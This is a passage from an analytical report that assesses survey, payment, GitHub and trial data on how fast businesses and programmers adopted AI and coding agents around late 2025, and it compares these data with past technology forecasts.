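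Another weakness of the survey is that it counts a three-person shop as much as a bank. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. By early October, the averages Willison charted had reached 40.7 percent for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3 percent for those with one to four. Bonney and colleagues found that the 18 percent of firms using AI in the winter employed 32 percent of workers. Large firms supply most of Anthropic's revenue, so the unweighted rate is a poor guide to its market.

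### Firms that pay for AI

Ramp's AI Index avoids the wording problem by measuring the share of Ramp's business customers that paid for an AI product in a given month. Those customers are keener on technology than most American firms, so the rates are high. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the index also misses free tools, AI built into other software, and how heavily a firm uses what it buys.

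Ramp's index of business AI adoption stood at 44.8 percent in October 2025, according to *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and was flat in November. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* asked whether a bubble was popping and argued that another surge would need a step-change, such as better models. Better models arrived in November, but the index did not surge. It rose about 2 points a month for most of 2025 but only 1.1 points a month from October to March 2026, when it reached 50.4 percent, nearly double its level at the start of 2025.

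By July, Ramp's figure was 56 percent, TechInformed reports. But Ramp had changed its method since March, which may account for part of the rise. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which introduced the new method, said the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own data doesn't really support that, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that overall adoption slowed in August.

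Anthropic's part of the index looks very different. The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic was 7 percent in March 2025, 14.3 percent in October, 34.4 percent in April 2026 and 43.8 percent in August. The ratio of payers to non-payers grew by about 12 percent a month from March to October, 21 percent a month from then to April, and 10 percent a month after that. Revenue growth followed the same pattern, surging in early 2026 and then returning to roughly its earlier rate.

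The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 20 points between October and April, while the share paying for any AI rose by 5.6 points up to March. Most of the firms that started paying Anthropic that winter must therefore have already been paying another AI provider.

Some measures based on payment data can't show a decline in use. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* calls a business an "adopter" if it has ever paid for an AI service and a "user" if it is paying in the period being measured. Cancellations therefore reduce the share of users but not the adoption rate.

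### What workers report

In two surveys, workers report their own AI use. Gallup draws a random sample from its panel of American adults and asks employees how often they use AI in their role. More than 22,000 took part in autumn 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, in which Bick, Blandin and Deming ask those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

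| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily (Gallup) | 10% | 12% | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| Use AI at least a few times a week (Gallup) | 23% | 26% | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Use generative AI for work (household survey) | 37.4% | 40.7% | 43.4% | 45.2% | |

Gallup's figures rise by one to three points every quarter. *Which Roles Use AI More Frequently in U.S. Workplaces?* (Kemp, 2026) reports increases in late 2025 that were in line with those earlier that year. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, also by Kemp, reports that the share of workers using AI at least a few times a year was flat that autumn, then rose from 46 to 50 percent by February. That is a large quarterly increase, but these are the lightest users, who have the least to do with coding agents. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* put the figure at 53 percent by August.

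The household survey is clearer, and shows no faster growth after November 2025. The largest rise in the share of users, 3.4 percentage points, came in the quarter ending that November, too early for models released that month to have caused it. The share rose by an average of 2.4 points a quarter over the year before November and 2.2 points a quarter over the next half-year. The result is the same for the ratio of users to non-users, which allows for the share's ceiling of 100 percent.

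Both surveys depend on people knowing when they are using AI and being willing to say so. The reported rates did not jump, so there is no sign that workers in general suddenly became more willing to admit to using it. Some doubters suggest that admitting it became respectable, but that should have made the rates jump even without any change in behaviour.

These surveys could easily miss a real change among programmers, though, because programmers are a small part of the workforce and most of them already used AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin, Deming and a co-author, Equitable Growth, 2026) pooled responses from nearly 14,000 workers surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026, and found adoption near or above 80 percent among computer programmers. A programmer who went from asking a chatbot occasional questions to running agents all day would have counted as an AI user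 in both August and May.

### Europe

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, surveys firms with at least ten employees once a year. It asks whether they use any of eight listed technologies, such as speech recognition and text-generating software, for any purpose. The share that did rose from 13.5 percent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), to 20 percent in 2025. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the 2025 rate ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark.

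Some national statistics offices have published 2026 results. In Germany the share of firms using AI rose from 26 to 37 percent, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland it reached 55 percent in the spring, up 17 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). These are big increases, but an annual survey can't show whether they happened before or after November.

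European and American figures for AI use differ mostly because the survey questions differ. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied this pattern to the old American figure of about 7 percent in early 2025 and got 34 percent, roughly the level of the Netherlands. The new Census question produced a figure only half as high, perhaps because respondents think of fewer uses when given a general question with a few examples than when given a list. In a survey described in Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*, 42 percent of small and medium-sized European companies used "artificial intelligence or algorithmic management", a still broader category.

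### More revenue without many more users

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was about 5.6 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of American firms using AI rose by only about 40 percent, after scaling the old Census figures to match the new ones. Revenue is the number of customers times average spending per customer, so if American firms are typical of the two companies' customers, average spending roughly quadrupled.

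That spending varies widely between firms, which averages don't show. TechInformed reports that in Ramp's data, the median business that pays for AI spends $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1 percent spends $7,401. A firm that moved from $12 to $7,401 would add as much revenue as 616 new customers of the same size spending $12 per employee, but the adoption rate wouldn't change because the firm was already counted. The top figure doesn't only reflect staff use of AI, since Ramp includes spending on rented AI chips, which companies that build their own AI products need in large quantities.

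Data on work hours show a similar gap between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In May 2026, 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it was involved in only 6.3 percent of all work hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). If users work the same hours as everyone else, that is 14 percent of their work time, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week. Bonney and colleagues found that firms' use was narrow too, with 57 percent of those with AI using it in three or fewer business functions.

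### Work other than programming

The most common uses of AI at work are still those of a chatbot, though we might expect that to change if agents were spreading through office work, as O'Laughlin and colleagues predicted. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that in the second quarter of 2026, 51 percent of workers who used AI did so for writing and editing, and 49 percent for search or research. Coding and automation were each used by 16 percent, or about 8 percent of all workers. Frequent users were nearly three times as likely as others to use AI for either coding or automation.

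Bick and his co-authors describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by a majority of the people who do them. AI use is highest, at around 60 percent each, for reading documents for technical information, preparing research reports and analysing data for trends. Both agents and chatbots can do these tasks, and neither survey separates use of one from use of the other.

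Records from the AI companies are better evidence because they show what people typed. The two best-known studies were published in September 2025, before the November models. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by researchers from OpenAI and Harvard, found that only about 4 percent of messages concerned programming and that most were unrelated to work. The Anthropic Economic Index classed 36 percent of conversations in the Claude app, and 44 percent of the traffic from API customers, as computer and mathematical tasks, most of them programming. So a good deal of business use of Claude was already outside programming. But a company that sorts invoices through the API isn't necessarily running an agent, and these figures measure traffic rather than spending. The prediction that at least a third of spending on agents would come from work other than programming by the end of 2026 remains untested.

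### The 95 percent that failed

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the most quoted figure on whether firms benefit from AI. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

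The 95 percent is the share of organisations studied that had not put a tool built for a specific task into successful use. Sixty percent had looked into such a tool, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had succeeded. Newspapers often reported the 95 percent as the failure rate for pilots, but it includes the 80 percent of organisations that never ran one. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, compared with the one in 20 implied by the headlines.

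Success also required users or executives to say that the tool had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee an hour a week could easily fail that standard if nobody measured the time saved. General chatbots did much better, with about 40 percent of organisations deploying one, but the report treated them as helping individuals more than profits. It also found that staff at more than 90 percent of the companies used personal AI accounts for work, and the count would exclude any gains from those accounts.

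The sample is small. If the 5 percent comes from the 52 interviews, it represents about three organisations, and the true share could plausibly be from 2 to 16 percent. People who attend AI sessions at conferences also aren't a random sample of managers. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended systems that learn and remember as the solution. Other surveys also find few firms with measurable gains, so the finding isn't worthless. But the research ended in mid-2025, so it isn't evidence about the November models.

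### Better evidence on firms

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average over the next three years.

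This is much stronger evidence than NANDA's, and it supports the same conclusion. But most of those three years came before November 2025, and an executive who reports no effect may have missed a small one. A firm whose sales vary by 5 percent from year to year wouldn't notice a 1 percent gain in productivity unless it set out to measure it.

A later European survey is a little more encouraging. Euronews' *AI benefits for businesses* (2026), from December, reports that only 21 percent of the EU firms using generative AI already saw benefits, and that many expected it to cut costs rather than increase sales. That share is low for a product that firms have had for up to four years, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost nobody gains.

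*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, compared changes in AI adoption and labour productivity across European countries from 2021 to 2025. Productivity tended to be higher where adoption was higher, and the link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, which are mostly older kinds of AI, not coding agents. The study can't show whether adoption led to higher productivity or the reverse, because firms that are doing well can afford more technology.

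Changes in employment are just as hard to find. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3 percent said it had increased, 2.0 percent said it had decreased and 95.7 percent saw no change. These percentages probably cover only firms that use AI, because in an earlier round the share reporting a change (5.4 percent) was larger than the share of all firms using AI (about 5 percent). If so, few firms using AI had hired or cut staff because of it by the time the new agents were arriving.

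### Workers who gain and firms that don't

Workers are much more positive than their employers. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65 percent of employees at organisations with AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. Of those using AI for coding, 77 percent reported a gain, compared with 68 percent of those using it for writing. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. People often misjudge how fast they work, but controlled trials of programmers can measure speed directly.

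The gains workers report are modest, even taken at face value. Nordqvist reports that the time workers said they had saved was 2.2 percent of all work hours in May 2026. If all of that time went into producing more, output per hour would be about 2.2 percent higher than without AI. Some of it will have gone into checking the AI's work, longer breaks or unnecessary reports instead. Even the full 2.2 percent is only 0.6 percent a year when spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared. Van Norden calculates that in Canada, a test would have needed about five years to have an even chance of detecting an increase of that size in productivity growth.

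It is therefore unsurprising that economists find little evidence of productivity gains from AI in national statistics. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* in November 2026 that the signs of such gains were "debatable and not large". The evidence of gains in data from firms is also debatable and limited.

Product-market fit depends on whether customers gain more than they pay, and some firms need to gain much more than others. The median business in Ramp's data spends $12 per employee a month. If an hour of an employee's time costs $50, saving a quarter of an hour a month would cover that, and the gain would be too small to show up in the firm's accounts. A firm spending $7,401 a month per employee on staff whose time costs $100 an hour would have to save 74 hours a month for each of them, or nearly half of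 a full-time job, unless it was also building AI into products it sells. The heavy spenders that supply most of Anthropic's revenue therefore have far more reason than the typical firm to look for measurable results, and to cut back if they don't find them.

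## What do developers report, and does their output bear it out?

Programmers used coding agents far more in mid-2026 than a year earlier. Shopify's internal records show a sharp rise in December 2025, and activity on GitHub sped up in the months that followed. Most developer surveys are conducted too far apart to confirm the date. It is much less certain that programmers got more done, because some developers wouldn't work without AI when METR tried to measure this.

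### What "using AI" leaves out

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 percent of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. The ratio of users to non-users roughly doubled each year, and most programmers were already using some kind of AI before Opus 4.5 came out. DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, found an even higher share in 2025, 90 percent, which leaves little room for growth even if the tools improve.

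The most quoted figure from Stack Overflow's 2025 survey is 84 percent, the share of developers who used AI or planned to (Tech Brew, 2025). O'Laughlin and colleagues gave it as the share using AI, which was only about five points lower. Neither figure measures how heavily people used AI. In the same survey, only 14 percent used agents daily.

Stack Overflow asked 1,100 people its question about agents again in late April 2026. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares the answers.

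| Do you use AI agents at work? | 2025 survey | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 37% |
| Weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Monthly or less often | 8% | 9% |
| No, but I plan to | 17% | 4% |
| No, I use other AI tools | 37% | 16% |
| No, I use no AI tools | 14% | 21% |

Daily use accounts for 23 of the 28 percentage points by which agent use rose. A survey question about "AI use" alone would have missed almost all of this increase, and might even have shown a decline, because the share using no AI went up. It is hard to believe that programmers in general became less likely to use AI, so the two surveys probably reached somewhat different people.

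### Who fills in the survey

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so they aren't a random sample. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 percent said they visited the site less for simple questions, and the number of responses fell from about 49,000 in 2025 to 31,000. The sample may be getting less representative if the heaviest AI users are the ones who no longer see the invitation.

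Suppose half of all programmers use agents daily. A survey will show 67 percent if daily users are twice as likely as others to respond, and 33 percent if they are half as likely. Either way, the bias multiplies the ratio of daily users to everyone else by a fixed factor, which cancels out when we compare two surveys with the same bias. In Stack Overflow's figures, that ratio rose 3.6-fold in about ten months. If actual use hadn't changed, daily users' likelihood of responding, relative to everyone else's, would have to have risen 3.6-fold. Daily agent use therefore almost certainly rose a lot, but two dates can't show when.

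The share of developers who use agents is much less certain than the change in that share. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 68 percent of professional developers used agents daily between May and July 2026, and that 90 percent used them at least weekly. Stack Overflow's figures from a month or two earlier were 37 and 50 percent. With 1,100 respondents, Stack Overflow's figures would usually be off by no more than three points by chance. The companies probably reached different people, and their respondents may have meant different things by "agent", since tools such as GitHub Copilot can either suggest the next line or do a whole job. JetBrains also sells coding tools, including agents. I would be wary of any headline that gives one of these numbers as the share of programmers who use agents.

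### Claude Code's path

JetBrains has no earlier figure for agents in general, but it has asked about Claude Code four times. The table combines the mid-2026 results with those in *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (JetBrains, 2026) and measures growth between the midpoints of the surveys.

| Survey | Use Claude Code at work | Users per 100 non-users | Monthly growth in that ratio |
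|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | about 3% | 3 | |
| September 2025 | about 12% | 14 | 45% |
| January 2026 | 18% | 22 | 13% |
| May–July 2026 | 39% | 64 | 24% |

Growth was very fast just after the launch, slowed in the autumn, and then nearly doubled in pace after January. The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic also grew fastest in the first months of 2026. JetBrains counts people rather than bills, so price changes can't have produced its result.

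The January and September figures come from a smaller survey than the other two, so switching between the surveys could create a false jump. JetBrains recruited most of the smaller sample through Instagram advertisements that didn't mention AI. But GitHub Copilot's figure was 29 percent both in January and in the larger survey the previous spring, which suggests that the two surveys reach similar people.

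Some of the growth replaced use of other tools. Between January and mid-2026, Copilot and Cursor lost a combined 14 percentage points, while Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex gained 34. Developers could name several tools, so the 20-point difference includes people who added an agent to the tools they already used.

The Pragmatic Engineer found a similar change of favourites. In its 2024 survey, Copilot and ChatGPT had more mentions than all other tools combined, according to Orosz's *Deepdive* (2026). Claude Code came first in The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), which is based on responses from nearly 1,000 subscribers. They answered in January and February, just after Orosz had told them that the new models were a tipping point. The invitation also promised a detailed report on AI tools, which would appeal most to people already interested in them.

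Developers also say that agents write much of their code. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), they attributed about 47 percent of the previous month's code to agents alone, 38 percent to themselves with AI help and 27 percent to themselves without it. These averages add up to 112 percent, partly because people chose from ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaled to total 100 percent, the agents' share is 42 percent. Only 22 percent of developers let agents write more than four-fifths of their code.

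JetBrains had no comparable figure from before November, but *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) has one. It reports a survey of 7,258 web developers, who put AI's share of their code at about twice the 28 percent reported in 2025. Both years' figures are guesses, since few developers track how much of their code AI writes.

### Trust and time saved

According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87 percent of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Most of that increase probably comes from a change in the question. Stack Overflow asked in 2025 whether people trusted the accuracy of AI, but in 2026 it offered several kinds of trust to choose from. The most popular answer, with 48 percent, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Even someone who thinks AI is often wrong could choose that answer. Only 23 percent trusted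 AI for many tasks.

Stack Overflow's April survey shows a more modest change. The share of developers who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57 to 47 percent, and the share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier fell from 56 to 44 percent. Favourable views of AI dropped from 70 to 60 percent between 2024 and 2025, then stood at 62 percent in 2026. Developers' opinions of AI seem to have stopped getting worse, as we would expect if the tools had improved, though an annual survey can't tie this to any particular model.

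But Atlassian, which makes project management software, found that the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28 percent noticed less friction in their work than before AI.

It would be odd if better agents saved so much less time. Developers may have spent more of the time saved on checking the output, or Atlassian may have surveyed different people. After a year of using an agent, developers may also no longer know how long a job would take by hand. VibecodedThis, in *JetBrains*, describes a study of 151 million logged actions by 800 developers, which found that AI tools had changed their work in ways they didn't notice. Records of what developers did are therefore better evidence than their estimates.

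### Shopify's December

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has such records. Its chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, presented them in April 2026 in *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. According to the summary in *The December 2025 Inflection*, use of AI tools grew by about 50 percent over 2025 before December, then rose much more steeply until nearly every engineer used them daily. Agents that run from the command line, such as Claude Code and Codex, gained the most.

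Like Willison, Parakhin thinks that small improvements in the models added up until they crossed a threshold. The date also matches Karpathy's, and it comes from a log rather than from memory.

But Shopify is only one company, and it is unusually keen on AI. It gave its engineers an unlimited token budget for Opus 4.6, so its data shows how much they used agents when they didn't have to think about the price. The choice of company is also a problem, because technology chiefs have more reason to discuss their usage data on a podcast, and are probably more likely to be invited, when it shows a sharp bend rather than a steady line.

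Shopify's calendar could explain part of the timing. Its customers' busiest weekend is at the end of November, and software companies often avoid risky changes before such a peak, so some programming may have been postponed until December. Figures for earlier Decembers would help test this. However, postponed work is unlikely to explain why use stayed high into the spring.

Downloads of Claude Code and Codex would cover many more companies. npm, a registry from which programmers install software, publishes download counts, but these don't show how many people use the agents. Ten programmers who each update an agent once a week account for about 43 downloads a month. If their company also runs the agent on a test server that reinstalls its software from scratch 100 times a day, the server can add 3,000 downloads a month. Programmers can also install both agents without npm, so a change in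 the recommended method could make npm downloads fall while use rises.

### Agents on GitHub

In February 2026, O'Laughlin and colleagues estimated that Claude Code wrote 4 percent of public commits on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They forecast that it would write more than 20 percent of daily commits by the end of the year.

Counts like this depend on agents signing their work, which Claude Code does by default. Codex doesn't sign commits, and work done inside a code editor often appears under the programmer's own name, as Amplifying (2026) explains. In August, Amplifying attributed 77 percent of the agent output it could see to Claude Code, but that share would presumably be lower if every agent signed its work.

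The closest later figures use different measures from the forecast. *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the share of commits involving AI rose tenfold in the year to August. If Claude Code's share had grown at that rate since February, it would have been about 13 percent in August and passed 20 percent in October. The forecast therefore looks plausible if Claude Code grew as fast as AI tools in general.

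GitHub itself counts pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes to a project. Its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), came out in October. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. These figures don't settle the forecast either, because they cover every agent and don't measure commits.

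The number of pull requests opened by agents rose about sixfold in the six months after March, to 110 million, which implies about 18 million in March. Claw Times, a minor site relaying a report by The Information, gives more than 17 million for March and roughly 4 million for September 2025. The two March figures are close, which makes the September figure more believable. If it is right, agents' pull requests grew by about 28 percent a month from September to March and 35 percent a month afterward. Growth was fast in both periods, so there is little sign of a single turning point, although the average for the first period could hide a change in November.

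GitHub calls its count a minimum, and it probably misses many agents. Pull requests without a detected agent also rose by roughly 60 to 80 percent between March and September, depending on how far above 40 percent the agents' share was. People working by hand seem unlikely to have become that much busier in half a year.

### When did GitHub's growth speed up?

Total commits can be counted without detecting agents, so they allow a rough test of the date. *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, which implies about 1.2 billion a month at the start. If that rise had been steady and ended in September 2026, GitHub would have recorded about 44 billion commits over the twelve months. Rojas gives the actual total as 34.3 billion.

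The total is lower because more of the growth came late in the year. Commits could have stayed flat until about February 2026 and then grown by a little over a quarter each month, or their growth could have accelerated gradually. We can't tell which happened from the annual total. But steady growth throughout the year doesn't fit, so the late growth is some of the best evidence that programming changed after the November models arrived. It could also reflect the models released in the summer of 2026.

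Repeating this test requires using one definition of a commit throughout. In the spring, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that 2026 was on pace for 14 billion. But the annual report counts 12.9 billion in the year to September 2025, so Daigle must have been counting something narrower, perhaps only public work. Calculating growth from a mix of the two series could give a very misleading rate.

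More commits also don't mean an equal increase in finished software. In the year that commits rose sixfold, merged pull requests (changes that projects accepted) rose fourfold. Commits per accepted change therefore rose by about half, perhaps because agents save their work more often than people do.

Merged pull requests are the better measure of delivered software, and a fourfold rise is very large. But GitHub counts a spelling fix the same as a new payment system, and someone working alone can accept an agent's changes without reading them. Some of the new projects may never have a user. Nothing close to a fourfold gain appears in company accounts or national productivity figures, and Uber's Andrew Macdonald couldn't connect the company's agent-written commits to more useful features.

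### The trial that developers didn't want to join

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because it compares similar tasks done with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

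This result predates the November models and most use of agents, so it is out of date as a measure of the tools. It is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates, including those from the winter of 2025–26.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
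|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither result from the second trial is enough on its own to rule out that AI made no difference. The change since the first trial is more convincing. If the estimates were independent, a difference as large as the one between the first group and the returning developers would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But the ten developers who returned weren't randomly selected, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much the speedup grew.

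The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

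Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, for a total saving of 38 percent. If the developer withholds three of those four from the trial, the measured saving drops to 20 percent.

Developers also sometimes abandoned tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one developer completed none of these tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off people who would have worked without AI for more money.

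METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that seems right for most of these problems. But the first trial showed that a developer's refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that AI makes them faster. VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* describes a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. An 18 percent cut in time per task would make them only 1.2 times as fast. Value and speed can differ, since an agent might let someone do work they couldn't have done otherwise, but the gap is a reason for caution.

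The refusals may tell us more about product-market fit than the times do. Ellis's test asks users how disappointed they would be to lose a product. These developers turned down paid work on their own projects rather than go without AI for half their tasks, which is more persuasive than most survey answers.

METR ran a follow-up to its study and published estimates, but it advises people not to rely on them. The estimates combine tasks from before and after November, so they can't show whether the new models made a difference. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Some reports have exaggerated METR's difficulties. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* says METR couldn't repeat its study, and VibecodedThis says the follow-up never happened.

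### Targets for using tokens

Targets for token use, such as the leaderboards at Uber and Amazon, make records of behaviour less reliable too. An engineer who had an agent read the same 500,000-token project 20 times while fixing a bug would add ten million tokens to their total. This would cost the employer $17.50 before discounts at GPT-5.2's launch price. A colleague who fixed the same bug with a short, precise instruction would rank lower.

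Employees gamed Amazon's leaderboard before the company scrapped it, according to VibecodedThis. This kind of gaming inflates token counts and the revenue of the companies that sell the tokens. It can also inflate the share of staff who use AI daily, since one pointless request a day is enough to count as a daily user. It has less effect on merged pull requests, unless managers start rewarding those too.

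Use of agents at Uber showed no sign of falling once the company began tracking costs. Across GitHub, which covers programmers more generally, agents' pull requests rose sixfold between March and September 2026, while tokenmaxxing was falling out of favour. Other companies may have kept their targets, so this isn't conclusive, but pressure from managers probably doesn't explain most of the growth.

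### Which indicators fit the date

The table sorts the main indicators by when they changed.

| Indicator | What happened | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI (Stack Overflow) | 44% in 2023, 79% in 2025 | Before November |
| AI tools at Shopify | Slow growth, then a steep rise | December 2025 |
| Claude Code at work (JetBrains) | 18% in January, 39% by mid-2026 | Early growth in 2025, then faster after January |
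| All commits on GitHub | Sixfold rise in a year | Sped up during the year, possibly from February |
| Daily use of agents (Stack Overflow) | 14% to 37% | Between June 2025 and April 2026 |
| Agents' pull requests | 4 million to 110 million a month in a year | Fast throughout |
| Trust in AI's output (Stack Overflow) | 31% to 87% | Can't tell, because the question changed |
| Time per task (METR) | 19% slower to between 4% and 18% faster | Can't tell |

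Only Shopify's series shows a turning point in the right month. The JetBrains and GitHub figures point to the first months of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue also surged. Together, the three make it more likely than not that there was a lasting change in how programmers work that winter, on top of growth that had begun well before. But all three measure activity, and the one experiment designed to measure the benefit can't show when it began.

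## How well have earlier claims about adoption held up?

Enthusiasts and sceptics have both made poor forecasts about new technology. In the last three years, sceptics have been worse at predicting how many people would use AI, while enthusiasts have more often been wrong about when things would happen. It is not yet clear whether the money spent on AI will pay off.

### A rule for keeping score

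Vague claims are easy to score in hindsight because the scorer can choose what they meant. Scoring a claim fairly requires its exact wording, its date, a measurable implication, and the outcome one to two years later. A claim counts as a miss if the event came late, because anyone who acted on the date would have been hurt by the delay. A claim hedged with "may" counts for less, whether it proves right or wrong. Findings about the past, such as the MIT report's 95 percent figure, get no score because they aren't forecasts.

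The choice of claims matters as much as the rule, because people remember famous blunders and successes and forget the rest. By August, the website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five of its 12 forecasts and marked four of those five as missed. But it collects "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme, so a success rate of one in five is probably too low for AI forecasts in general. The claims below are also well known, so they can show how forecasts about adoption go wrong but not how often they do.

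### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, telecom executives, investors and the US government repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was only about doubling each year. Over two years, traffic would grow about 158-fold at the popular rate and about fourfold at theirs.

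The faster rate may have been real for a few months in 1995 and 1996, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet. After that hardly anyone could check, because good public data ended when the government-funded backbone closed in 1995. But anyone could have shown the claim was wrong with simple arithmetic. Traffic that doubles every three months for six years grows 17 million-fold, and carrying it would have taken more than 600,000 high-capacity links across the United States, far more than all the existing fibre could handle.

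Odlyzko (2010) explained on a mailing list for network operators where the number came from. Mike O'Dell and John Sidgmore of the network company UUNet had been talking only about UUNet, and mostly about its capacity rather than its traffic. Other people mistook one company's building programme for everyone's demand. Treating Anthropic's computing orders, or its revenue in early 2026, as a measure of demand for AI in general is a similar mistake.

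Many of the people who financed the internet lost money through this mistake, even though adoption was fast and lasting. Coffman and Odlyzko write in *Growth of the Internet* that the telecom crash of 2000 came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded demand. Traffic was still doubling every year at the time.

Sceptics misjudged the same growth. In a 1995 book, quoted in a collection of predictions at Elon University, the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll noted that the number of connected machines was doubling every year and wrote that this "can't continue for long", because at that rate everyone on earth would be online by 2003. He was right that this wouldn't happen, as only about one person in eight was online by then. But internet traffic kept doubling for years, partly because people already online used it more.

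### Surges that faded and one that didn't

Expert systems, the business AI of the 1980s, applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Many large firms then built their own expert systems.

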